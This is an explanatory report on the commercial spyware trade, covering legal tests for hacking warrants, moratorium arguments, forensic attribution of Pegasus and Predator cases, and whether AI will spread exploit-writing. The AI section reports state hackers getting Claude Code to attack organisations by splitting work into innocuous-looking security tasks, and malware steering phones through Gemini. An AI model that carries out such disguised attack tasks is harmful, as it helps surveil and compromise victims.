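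Necessity depends on whether the hacking would work and whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same result. The judge would ask what else the detectives have tried. The request would fail if they could read the same messages on a phone already seized from one of the man's customers. It would have a better chance if they had followed him for weeks without finding his supplier and arresting him now would warn that supplier.

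Proportionality means weighing the benefit against the harm to people's rights. Stopping a supply of guns is a large benefit, but the spyware could collect years of private photographs, messages from the man's family, conversations with his lawyer and the voices of strangers near him in a restaurant. The judge could reduce the harm by limiting the police to messages and calls from the one app, barring use of the microphone and camera, and ordering them to delete anything irrelevant.

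Spyware can enforce some of these limits. NSO Group configures Pegasus for each customer, with settings the customer can't change. Pegasus also keeps a log that its operators can't alter. But NSO can audit that log only with the customer's permission, so the court would need its own right to inspect it.

Now suppose the man is a journalist and the police want to know who gave him a document about a minister's corruption. The request should fail, because the police are trying to protect the minister, not the public. The request would also break NSO's standard terms, which exclude "exposure of wrongdoing by the government" from their definition of a national security threat.

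The tests therefore distinguish clearly between these two requests, provided someone independent applies them. In a weakly governed state, where courts, legislature and press do little to check the security services, the judge may approve whatever the police ask for or never see the request. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, is quoted by Feldstein and Kot as writing that a system for controlling surveillance technology "hardly exists". He argued that the law sets limits but nobody enforces them.

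### The case for stopping sales

Many opponents of the trade want a moratorium until governments build the missing system of enforcement. Korzak describes two calls for one. In 2021, dozens of organisations and experts asked states to immediately stop the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology. The UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression called for a moratorium until international rules could guarantee respect for human rights.

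The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, argued in *Preliminary Remarks on Modern Spyware* (2022) that the most effective response to spyware as powerful as Pegasus would be an EU ban on developing or using it. Its reasoning was that EU law protects the "essence" of each fundamental right, a core that governments may not take away even for a good reason. Pegasus can collect so much that its target has no privacy left, the EDPS argued, so using it cannot be proportionate even when necessary.

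The EDPS allowed for rare exceptions. Media reports had suggested that customers could switch off parts of Pegasus, and the EDPS accepted that a limited version might pass the tests in a very serious situation, such as an imminent terrorist attack. By that reasoning, the judge would probably have to refuse the police's original request for the gun-smuggling warrant. The narrower version is harder to decide because it avoids much of the intrusion, but no attack is imminent. The argument is therefore strongest against spyware that collects everything, and weaker if a court can reliably limit what the police collect.

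The EDPS also doubted whether courts could trust evidence from a hacked phone, since the attacker controls the device and leaves few traces. NSO Group replies that Pegasus can only view and copy data, and that it is "technologically impossible" for it to add, alter or delete anything. That can't be true in general, because Pegasus deletes traces of its own activity. A defence lawyer would therefore have good reason to ask whether evidence had been planted, though this doesn't show that anyone has used Pegasus to do so.

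Human rights groups focus on whether vendors can control their customers. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with ten other organisations to support WhatsApp in court, argues that NSO contradicts itself about what it can see. NSO has claimed that it can't get enough data to tell whether a customer misused Pegasus, but its co-founder Shalev Hulio said in 2019 that it couldn't act without being able to check. An NSO employee told a reporter that when a customer hacks a phone anywhere, "we get a report immediately". The first two statements could both be true if NSO checks logs only after a complaint and with the customer's consent, but the employee's account of immediate reports is harder to reconcile with NSO's claim.

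Access Now also points out that abuses take a long time to uncover. Investigators took two to four years to link Pegasus to the cases of three murdered journalists. Cutting off a customer that late can't protect the people it has already targeted, who may never get an explanation. Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* criticised NSO's first report, published in 2021, for ignoring compensation and other remedies for victims. NSO has since acknowledged that its confidentiality agreements prevent it from telling victims what happened or confirming who its customers are.

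### How the sides answer each other

Opponents of the trade reject the claim that encryption has left police without alternatives. Access Now cites a 2016 report by security experts, including former US officials, who expected new technology to give investigators other sources of information that would "more than fill many of the gaps" left by encryption. It also lists US agencies that recommend encryption to protect government communications. The first argument is the stronger reply, because NSO also opposes weakening encryption for everyone. But it doesn't address cases where the only evidence is inside an encrypted conversation.

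The EDPS also disputes the idea that hacking phones is much safer than a backdoor. A vendor that keeps a flaw secret leaves it open on every phone of the same kind, including those of people no government is investigating. The EDPS thinks this danger would remain even under strict rules. Bellovin and colleagues recognise the same danger but expect a duty to report flaws to reduce it. Finding out how often other attackers obtain the flaws that governments use could partly settle the disagreement.

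Vendors respond to calls for a halt by arguing that governments would still need to investigate terrorists and criminals, and might turn to mass surveillance or backdoors instead. NSO also complains that the WhatsApp ruling leaves its competitors free to continue. Supporters of rules add that strict standards could drive the worst companies underground. Some experts raised the same concern with The Record about the Pall Mall guidelines, even though those are voluntary.

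Supporters of a halt reply that voluntary rules make vendors look respectable without changing their behaviour, and they point to NSO's use of the Pall Mall consultation in its publicity. Korzak, who doesn't call for a halt, notes that the governments that would write and enforce the rules are also the industry's customers, so any that benefit from weak oversight have little reason to strengthen it.

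### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy a society should give up to prevent a serious crime. The rest depends on three questions that evidence can help answer.

One question is whether vetting keeps spyware away from governments that would abuse it. NSO reported fewer complaints in 2022 and 2023 and credited its own checks, but victims seldom know they have been hacked, so a fall in complaints is weak evidence. NSO reported three investigations and one customer cut off for 2024, but its report on 2025 gave no such figures, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, a TechCrunch article from January 2026. The value of Paragon's promise to sell only to democracies also depends on how it decides which countries qualify. In *Paragon spyware*, Access Now asks the company's owner for its criteria, its client list and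 what it plans to do if a country's government changes.

Another question is whether the tools stay with the agencies that bought them. If they do, hacking one suspect's phone is far less dangerous to everyone else than a backdoor would be. If exploits regularly reach criminals or hostile states, that advantage shrinks, and vetting the original buyer offers less protection.

The last question is whether sanctions, court orders and export rules change what vendors do. If they don't, the cases for new rules and for a ban both weaken, because both depend on enforcement. *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (2026) concludes that neither national regulation nor international norms have meaningfully constrained these companies. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) describes a more hopeful argument, that the spread of spyware is not inevitable and US courts can hold vendors liable. The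 WhatsApp case offers evidence for both positions. NSO told the court that the order against it could destroy the company, but in June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of violating that order by again trying to lure WhatsApp users into downloading Pegasus, according to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026).

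## Opposing views on what AI will change

Some writers expect AI to spread hacking ability much as spyware vendors did, only faster. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. Few people could find flaws in modern phones and turn them into reliable exploits, so advanced hacking was scarce.
2. Vendors hired those experts and sold their work to states that could not have built such tools themselves.
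3. Many buyers used the tools against journalists, activists and political opponents.
4. Some tools leaked to people the vendors had never sold to.
5. Sanctions, lawsuits and export rules came only after dozens of governments had bought.
6. AI is now making the experts' skill cheap.
7. Hacking ability will therefore spread again, with similar abuse, but faster and with fewer points at which anyone can stop it.

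The first five steps are about the past and the sixth is about today's AI models. The conclusion also assumes, though its supporters don't always say so, that AI will help attackers more than it helps the companies that patch phones, and that nobody will be able to control who uses the strongest models. Critics mostly accept the history and dispute either step 6 or one of these assumptions.

The claim about speed is the easiest to defend. Training an expert takes years, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an essay on the law and national security website Just Security, identifies writing exploits as the work that AI makes faster. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, and writing an exploit takes experts a lot of time. Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that the AI company Anthropic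 announced on 7 April 2026, can reportedly write the exploit itself, perhaps within minutes or hours of finding the flaw. Some flaws that attackers used to ignore may then become worth exploiting.

### Three channels from AI to more spyware

The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* (May 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument that deals directly with spyware. It describes three ways AI could spread spyware.

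The first is that existing vendors with moderately skilled staff could use AI to search more code for flaws and replace patched exploits sooner. This might shorten gaps like the one Intellexa's customers faced after Google patched Chrome in 2023. The Council adds that a vendor with lower development costs has less to recover from its customers, so sanctions that reduce its income are less likely to put it out of business.

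New vendors can also enter the market, because a start-up would need less money to build its first product. The Council recognises that the same savings could also make vendors lose sales, since some governments might build their own tools and stop buying.

The third channel concerns the people who use the tools. They need skill to run an intrusion even when someone else has supplied the exploits, and AI can automate some of that skill. The Council cites Coruna and DarkSword, two kits of iPhone exploits that reached organised criminals. These kits are good evidence for step 4, because they show that exploits can spread once someone has packaged them, but they only weakly support this channel, because the Council doesn't identify any part that AI played in either case.

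The zero-day in the essay's title is also less alarming than the Council suggests. The Council writes that the flaw would have let attackers get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, across Google's products. But according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, and an attacker needed a valid username and password to use it. Google's analysts had high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the exploit code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. That use of AI was new, but this flaw was much simpler than the chain of exploits needed to take over a phone.

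Mythos Preview is better evidence for step 6, since it found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser during testing.

### Why restricting a model may only buy time

Anthropic decided Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple and Google, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Just Security argues that such a restriction "only buys time". Other American companies were likely to develop similar models, and Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American ones within months, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

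Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reaches the same conclusion in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*. He writes that efforts to contain the spread of AI "will probably fail" because companies leak their code and rivals copy one another's advances. His example of a leak is the 512,000 lines of code that Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. That example doesn't support his point very well, because program code is of limited use without the trained model, but his argument about rivals is much stronger.

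Events soon supported it. In April, Goldstein cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. By mid-May, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, was comparably good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's restriction had therefore kept this level of ability off the market for only a few weeks. In June, the heads of the British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

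OpenAI still controls access to GPT-5.5 now that the model is generally available, because it runs the model on its own computers and can refuse requests or close accounts. A government that expects a developer to cut it off would care more about how soon it can download an open-weight model of similar capability.

Delaying attackers' access to an AI model can also help. Apple and Google write the operating systems for nearly all smartphones, so if they get the model first, they can fix some flaws before most attackers can look for them with a comparable one. How much this helps depends on how many flaws they fix and how quickly the fixes reach people's phones.

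### Phones that cost too much to hack

Some security experts think AI will eventually favour defenders. Bruce Schneier makes this case in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay published on Schneier on Security in May 2026. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. It fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them against an updated browser. Schneier expects developers to routinely search for flaws this way as they write software, and to remove most of them before release.

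Defenders can make an exploit chain useless by removing any one of its flaws, so the argument can apply to spyware even if phones are never perfect. Suppose a chain needs four flaws, one for each layer of a phone's defenses. If a vendor has an 80 percent chance of having a usable flaw for each layer, it has a complete chain about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If defenders cut the chance at each layer to 50 percent, that falls to about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice one layer's flaws may depend on another's, but small gains at each layer could greatly reduce how often vendors have a complete chain.

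The same arithmetic can favour attackers. If AI raises the vendor's chance of breaking each layer from 80 to 95 percent, the vendor has a complete chain about 81 percent of the time.

Phone makers can also prevent some flaws altogether. The Atlantic Council recommends programming languages such as Rust, which rule out many of the memory errors that spyware depends on. Such a language would have stopped the first stage of FORCEDENTRY but not its sandbox escape, which corrupted no memory. The zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI also relied on a logic error, which a safer language would not have prevented.

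Schneier thinks defenders will win in the end, but he expects the next few years to be more dangerous. Many devices can't receive patches, many others don't get them, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one. Phones are easier to patch than most machines because their makers can send updates directly to users. But protection is still uneven, as Samsung's late patches showed, and a new phone that gets prompt updates benefits more than an old one.

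*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments for each side of the debate over whether AI favours attack or defence, and finds no single answer. One argument for defence is that attackers must get through every layer, while one for offence is that they need to succeed only once. Both apply to phone spyware, because a vendor has to defeat all of a phone's protections but can sell one working chain of exploits to many customers.

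If defenders succeeded, fewer governments would probably be able to hack phones, but some still could. A large intelligence agency might pay $50 million for access that a small police force could no longer afford.

### Developers who can see their users

Other critics think AI developers have more control over their users than spyware vendors have over theirs. NSO says it can check a customer's log only with that customer's permission. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, so it can look for signs of hacking without asking the user's permission.

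In 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and cut off the group's access. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* points out that Anthropic could detect and cut off the group only because the hackers used a proprietary model. Developers can also use each case to get better at detecting other users who try the same thing.

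The Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an example closer to spyware. PROMPTSPY is a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap. It can therefore operate an unfamiliar phone without a person directing each step, but this ability depends on a service that Google controls. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the program.

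AI developers also have less to lose by turning a customer away. NSO lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue when it suspended or cut off six customers. An AI company with millions of users loses almost nothing when it bans one account, so it has less reason to accept a doubtful explanation.

This control has limits. The Chinese group got Claude to help by dividing its work into small tasks and presenting them as work to fix security problems, and a handful of its intrusions succeeded. Developers may also see what a user is doing without knowing who the user is. Google's analysts found a professional trade in anonymous access to AI models, with software that registers new accounts automatically. A security service could buy such access to spread its work across many accounts that look unrelated. PROMPTSPY's operators had also prepared for a ban by building in a way to replace the program's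 access keys remotely.

None of these controls applies to open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers. This view is therefore most persuasive if the best hacking ability stays in models that developers host themselves.

### Packaged attacks instead of elite skill

A different objection is that AI won't turn most attackers into experts. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) argues that many criminals will never find a new flaw in an operating system, but may buy services that use AI to write convincing messages, adapt published exploits and guide the buyer after a break-in. He calls this "capability packaging". He also cites a British government assessment that only highly capable groups are likely to make full use of frontier AI in the near term.

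*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, supports this view with recent cases. Attacks by groups that use AI rose by 89 percent between 2024 and 2025, but most used familiar methods. Between 2025 and 2026, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The operator used AI to search hundreds of servers automatically, but still directed every stage. CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain most, because they can recognise model mistakes that less skilled attackers often miss.

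Faster versions of known attacks can do a great deal of damage. Google's analysts found that a criminal group called TeamPCP took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal large numbers of passwords and other login details, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on ordinary ones. That would matter for one-click spyware, which relies on the target clicking a link.

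The weakest part of the CSIS case is its reassurance about zero-days. The essay, written in spring 2026, describes a large gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and what attackers use, partly because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. It adds that the gap remains "for now". GPT-5.5 was generally available by mid-May, so Anthropic's restriction could no longer do much to maintain the gap.

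Pegasus also fits the idea of packaging better than the idea's supporters suggest, because police officers could use it without becoming expert hackers. AI services that package known attacks would mostly harm people who fall for a trick or haven't installed updates, but services that package new exploit chains would also threaten careful people with updated phones, as Pegasus did. The important question is therefore whether AI can produce new exploit chains.

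### Where the comparison is weak

Rules based on a product's purpose or its named buyer are much harder to apply to AI models than to spyware. Vendors make spyware for one purpose and sell it to particular governments, so officials can require an export licence for each sale or blacklist the company without disrupting much else. An AI model is a general-purpose product that millions of people use for ordinary work. Mozilla and an attacker could send it almost the same request to find flaws in Firefox, and the difference lies in what each does with the answer.

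AI could also let governments bypass spyware vendors instead of making those vendors richer. Israel's export licences, the US blacklist and WhatsApp's lawsuit put pressure on companies. If a government uses AI to find its own exploits, there is no vendor to sanction or sue. But vendors also supply the implant, servers, training and upkeep. Until AI can do most of that too, governments with few engineers will probably keep buying from vendors, who may gain from AI before they lose customers to it.

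Dream, a company that NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio started with the former Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz, falls between the two business models. It sells to governments, as NSO does, but its products are for defence. Dream's *Sovereign AI and National Cyber-Defense Platform for Nation States* describes one of them as finding and patching vulnerabilities without human direction. Dream also helps governments build their own AI models, which they run in their own data centres. Hulio says the company has no access to the governments' information, according to Globes' *Dream Security raises $260m at $3b valuation* (2026). Globes links some of the investors' interest to a US decision in June 2026 to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

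According to SC Media UK's *Former NSO Group head advocates for sovereign AI*, Dream had expanded to more than 12 countries by October, and Hulio was arguing that AI was too important for outsiders to control. These accounts contain no evidence that any customer has used Dream's products to attack anyone, and Dream's models are much smaller than the leading American ones. Still, the accounts show a limit to the argument about developers' control, because a government that runs its own model doesn't have to let a foreign developer see its requests. Washington's restrictions give governments another reason to want their own models.

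Downloaded models also stay useful longer than leaked exploits. A patch can make a stolen exploit useless on every updated phone, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. They can keep using it to search each new version of a phone's software for flaws. The model may still become less useful over time, because phone makers will have checked that software with newer models and removed many of the flaws it could find.

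Two of these differences, general-purpose use and permanent copies, make AI harder to control than spyware. But a developer that hosts its own model can see more of what its users do than NSO says it can. The spyware record is a better guide to what governments do once they have hacking tools than to how they will get them.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

Lohn separately considers cases where developers control access to a capability, where they control it only partly, and where anyone can obtain it. This is useful because evidence that Anthropic can stop one group of hackers has little bearing on a model that people can download. The main disagreements also need different kinds of evidence.

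| Disagreement | Would support the warning | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can sellers keep tools from abusers? | Governments that passed vendors' checks often commit abuses | Such governments rarely do, even where investigators have looked closely |
| Do tools stay with their buyers? | Criminals get government exploits while they still work on many phones | Leaks are rare or involve exploits that no longer work |
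| Do controls slow the trade? | Blacklisted vendors keep their customers, investors and exploits | They lose them, and other vendors don't take their place |
| Can AI replace experts? | People with little training use AI to build a full chain against an updated phone | AI finds separate flaws, but experts still have to turn them into a working chain |
| Can developers control access? | Banned users soon return or switch to equally capable open-weight models | Developers stop most attacks early, and open-weight models stay well behind |
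| Does AI make phones safer? | Exploit chains become cheaper and work for longer | They become more expensive and stop working sooner |

The last question is especially easy to misjudge from a single figure. Google counted 17 zero-days in mobile software in 2023, and the count later fell to 9 and rebounded to 15. The fall might mean that phones had become safer or that attackers had become better at hiding, and the rebound came partly from longer exploit chains. Exploit prices are ambiguous too, because they can rise when flaws become harder to find or when more governments want to buy. Prices that kept rising would be stronger evidence that defenders were winning if exploits also stopped working sooner and fewer governments could get into updated phones.

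## Has vetting customers prevented abuse?

Vetting has not prevented abuse, though it may have reduced it. Researchers have found commercial spyware on the phones of journalists, lawyers, activists and opposition politicians, both in autocracies and in European Union countries that would pass almost any vendor's checks.

Journalists can be genuine suspects, so hacking one isn't necessarily abuse. To show abuse, an investigator has to establish that someone attacked the phone with spyware, which government was responsible, and that it had no good legal reason. The public evidence is usually strong about the attack and weaker about which government was responsible. It is weakest about the legal reason, because governments rarely publish their warrants.

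### How investigators find spyware

A phone keeps records of which programs have run, which have crashed and how much data each has sent. Forensic researchers compare those records with traces left by earlier attacks. The evidence is strongest when they also recover the attack code, as Citizen Lab did with FORCEDENTRY.

Amnesty International examined the phone of Maati Monjib, a Moroccan human rights activist, and found records of a program called "BH" running between April 2018 and March 2019. Amnesty thought the letters stood for Bridgehead, a first component that downloads the rest of Pegasus. An apparent NSO sales script has since supported that interpretation. The script, which became public through WhatsApp's lawsuit, describes a "BH" that installs the main spyware, according to *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* (2026), by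 OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.

Examining a phone and finding no spyware proves much less than finding some, because spyware deletes its traces, phones overwrite old records, and people replace their phones. Android phones also keep less of the information that investigators need than iPhones do. Even a clear trace seldom shows what the attacker took.

Researchers can also look for a vendor's servers, which doesn't require access to anyone's phone. Spyware servers answer requests in recognisable ways, so researchers scan the internet for machines that match and then look for phones that contact them. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) combined scans for servers used by Paragon's Graphite with forensic tests on phones. The scans pointed to suspected customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. A matching server suggests that someone has installed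 the product, but it doesn't show whom they hacked or whether a judge approved.

Apple and WhatsApp can detect attacks on people who suspect nothing, and they warn them. Researchers treat an Apple warning as strong evidence that someone targeted the phone's owner with this kind of spyware. But the warning doesn't identify the product or the government, or show whether the attack succeeded, so the phone still needs a forensic test. In November 2021 Apple warned some Thai activists. Their phones led researchers to the infections described in Citizen Lab's *GeckoSpy*, which confirmed that at least 30 people had been infected with Pegasus.

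Leaked documents are most useful for proving that a government bought spyware. The files stolen from Hacking Team in 2015 name Morocco's domestic intelligence service, the DGST, as an end user, as Bautista, Layan and colleagues recount in *Codename “Morgan”* (2026). The files also show that an Emirati company paid about €160,000 a year for maintenance, but invoices like these don't show whose phones the DGST hacked.

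### Identifying the government responsible

Vendors route attacks through servers that hide the customer's location, so investigators usually have to infer which government used the spyware.

An operator's other targets can help identify the government behind an attack. According to Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn*, four operators used Pegasus to hack 36 phones belonging to staff at Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, in July and August 2020. One operator hacked 18 of the phones and otherwise spied mainly on people inside Saudi Arabia, so the researchers attributed it to the Saudi government with medium confidence. They linked another to the United Arab Emirates in the same way.

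Operators also make mistakes. Uzbekistan's security service tested whether Kaspersky's antivirus software would detect the spyware it had bought from Candiru, and it used an official government web domain to control the spyware. These mistakes exposed the service and led researchers to other Candiru customers, including Saudi Arabia, according to Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*.

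Physical access to a phone can be stronger evidence of who infected it than anything on a server. In 2026 researchers found spyware called NoviSpy on a Serbian student's phone after police took it during questioning. Amnesty concluded that the Serbian authorities were infecting phones while they held the owners, as Starks reported in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026). Pegasus infects phones over the network, so it doesn't leave this evidence.

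### From Ahmed Mansoor to Jamal Khashoggi

Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, gave researchers their first look at Pegasus. In August 2016 he received text messages promising secrets about torture in Emirati prisons if he opened a link. He sent the messages to Citizen Lab, where researchers opened the link on their own iPhone and captured a chain of three zero-days, which Apple soon patched (Marczak and Scott-Railton, *The Million Dollar Dissident*, 2016).

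That is about as strong as evidence of an attempted attack gets, although Mansoor never opened the link, so his own phone was not infected. The evidence that the Emirati government was responsible is circumstantial. Attackers had already tried to infect Mansoor with FinFisher's software in 2011 and Hacking Team's in 2012, and few besides the government had both a reason to spy on him and access to three companies that said they sold only to governments. Emirati police arrested him in 2017, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

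In Mexico, Citizen Lab and local groups had identified 25 targets by 2019, including journalists, lawyers, the widow of a murdered reporter, international experts investigating the disappearance of 43 students, and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. Most of the evidence was text messages with links to NSO's servers, so it proves attempts more often than infections. The government denied spying on the targets. The targeting of the tax campaigners is one of the clearest signs of misuse anywhere, because it is hard to think of a security reason for hacking them.

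Mexico's next president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, promised that such spying had ended. In 2022 researchers reported that Pegasus had infected the phones of two journalists and a human rights defender between 2019 and 2021, during his presidency.

Saudi agents killed the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. The spyware evidence in his case concerns people close to him. Citizen Lab was tracking a Pegasus operator it linked to Saudi Arabia when it noticed an infected phone in Quebec. The networks the phone used matched the movements of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident who was exchanging messages with Khashoggi. Researchers then found a fake parcel notification on Abdulaziz's phone, with a link to a Pegasus server. They published their findings the day before the murder.

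Amnesty later found that Pegasus had infected the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, four days after his death. Citizen Lab found an attempt to infect the phone of his wife, Hanan Elatr, months before the murder, while Emirati officials had it at Dubai airport, but couldn't confirm that the attempt succeeded. NSO denied that its technology was involved in the murder. The evidence shows that Pegasus was used against people close to Khashoggi, but not that it helped the killers. Turkish authorities kept Khashoggi's own phones, and nobody has published a forensic analysis of them.

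### The list of 50,000 phone numbers

In 2021 Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories, a non-profit newsroom in Paris, obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They shared it with 17 media organisations in an investigation called the Pegasus Project. The journalists believed that NSO's customers had selected these numbers as possible targets.

The 50,000 numbers on the list don't all belong to hacked phones, though they are often described that way. A customer might enter a number and never attack it, or attack it and fail. Reporters identified the owners of more than 1,000 of the numbers, and Amnesty examined 67 of the phones. It found infections on 23 and signs of an attempted infection on 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had changed phones. More than half of the tested phones had traces of Pegasus, but that rate can't be applied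 to the whole list, because Amnesty tested only the phones of people whom reporters could find and who agreed to help.

NSO denied that the phone numbers were a list of Pegasus targets and suggested that they came from a routine service for checking whether a phone is connected to a network. But on some phones, traces of Pegasus began within minutes or seconds of the time recorded beside the phone's number on the list. Repeated matches this close are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

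Later findings also tie the list to Pegasus. In August 2021 Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phones of nine Bahraini activists, five of whom were on the list, CTech reported. In 2026 a former Moroccan intelligence officer named colleagues who had volunteered to let NSO hack their phones in a demonstration. Reporters at OCCRP and its partners found the colleagues' numbers on the list. This supports the journalists' account of where the list came from and also shows that some entries were only tests.

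The journalists attributed just over 12,000 of the numbers to Morocco. Bautista and colleagues caution that Morocco may not have hacked them all. They published a letter showing that Panama paid NSO $8 million in 2012 for a system that could monitor 300 phones at once. Nobody outside the trade knows how large Morocco's licence was, but a customer with a 300-phone licence would have to go through 40 full sets of targets to cover 12,000 numbers.

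India's response to the Pegasus Project shows how hard it is to settle a disputed case. Journalists had found Indian reporters and opposition politicians on the list, and the government refused to tell the Supreme Court whether it used Pegasus. A court-appointed committee examined 29 phones and reported in August 2022 that it had found malware on five, but it couldn't conclude that the malware was Pegasus. The chief justice said the government had not cooperated.

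The committee's tests of just 29 phones didn't prove that an Indian agency had used Pegasus on their owners, and they provide little evidence about whether one had used it on anyone else. The owners had handed in the phones, the committee tested them long after many of the suspected attacks, and the court didn't publish the full technical findings. Amnesty had found traces of Pegasus on other Indian phones in 2021, and it found more on journalists' phones in 2023. Some of the government's supporters still said the committee's result had cleared the government.

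### Morocco and the former intelligence officer

Morocco has denied using Pegasus since the first reports in July 2021, which its government called false (Armel, 2021, *Morocco Denies Using Pegasus Spyware to Target Journalists and Officials*). It sued Amnesty and Forbidden Stories for defamation in France (Arab News, 2021, *Morocco files French libel suit over Pegasus spyware claim*). French and German courts rejected or dismissed Morocco's cases against its accusers, though those rulings don't establish that the accusations were true.

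In July 2026 Forbidden Stories and its partners published the account of a man they call Safir, who worked for the DGST for about a decade. He said officers submitted phones that intelligence chiefs had approved for hacking, then downloaded the results from a dashboard. He confirmed that the DGST had selected the journalist Omar Radi as a target. Amnesty had reported traces of Pegasus on Radi's phone in 2020, and a month later prosecutors charged him with espionage and rape. A court sentenced him to six years in prison after a trial that the European Parliament criticised as unfair, and the king pardoned him in 2024.

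Pro-government media attacked the investigation. Le360's *Pegasus, Season Two* (2026) dismissed it as the work of "a single questionable source". The North Africa Post's *Accusation without proof, Forbidden Stories mired in anti-Moroccan agenda* (2026) pointed out that nobody had produced a contract, an invoice or an export licence.

The complaint about missing paperwork is fair. Safir says a private company, FSSYS Maroc, signed for the equipment so that no document would mention the DGST. That may be true, but it makes his account harder to disprove, so it shouldn't count as evidence in its favour. The complaint that the account rests on a single source is wrong, because a second former intelligence officer confirmed that the DGST had used an intermediary and had targeted a journalist. Safir's description of the dashboard also matched images from WhatsApp's lawsuit.

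Other evidence doesn't depend on Safir. A French foreign intelligence memo from December 2022, now in a French court file, states that Morocco and the United Arab Emirates had used NSO's products since at least 2017. *Σκάνδαλο Pegasus* (Φραντζής, 2026) reports that an attacker's account attributed to Morocco's system was used against both French targets and Spain's defence and interior ministers. Forbidden Stories' *While France was considering buying Pegasus, Morocco was spying on its ministers* reports that seven French ministers' phones were infiltrated in 2019. Together with the forensic traces, this evidence makes Morocco's denial very hard to believe.

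Bautista and colleagues could not verify that the Emirates gave Morocco access to Pegasus, and their sources disagreed about who paid. The journalists attributed the selection of King Mohammed VI's own number to Morocco, so either someone in the security services was watching the palace or the journalists assigned some numbers to the wrong customer.

### Spyware inside the European Union

Abuse cases in the European Union are a harder test of vetting than those in autocracies, because EU countries have elections, independent courts and privacy laws. Abuse in an autocracy might only mean that the vendor approved a customer it should have refused.

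In 2022 Citizen Lab reported that at least 65 people connected with Catalonia's independence movement had been targeted with spyware, nearly all of them with Pegasus. The targets included members of the European Parliament, every Catalan president since 2010, lawyers and relatives. Forensic tests confirmed infections in at least 51 cases. Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence of a link to the Spanish authorities but didn't formally attribute the attacks to them.

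Spain's intelligence chief then told a parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 of these people, with a judge's approval. The government dismissed her soon afterwards. Her admission partly establishes who was responsible, but it makes abuse harder to judge, because Catalan leaders had organised an illegal referendum in 2017 and a judge might reasonably have approved surveillance of some of them. That doesn't explain the spying on the other 47, or why anyone needed to read the messages of people's lawyers.

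Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish opposition senator, 33 times in 2019. He was running his party's parliamentary election campaign for much of that time, and state television broadcast altered versions of messages taken from his phone. The ruling party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, admitted in January 2022 that Poland had bought Pegasus but denied that anyone had used it against the opposition. The government that took power in 2023 opened the files, which led to the recent charges against nine people.

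The Greek cases involve Predator, Intellexa's spyware. Citizen Lab confirmed that Predator had infected the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, in 2021. The European Parliament's technical staff found that Nikos Androulakis, now leader of the opposition party PASOK, had received a Predator link, which he didn't open. Greece's data protection authority identified 87 people who had received messages with such links.

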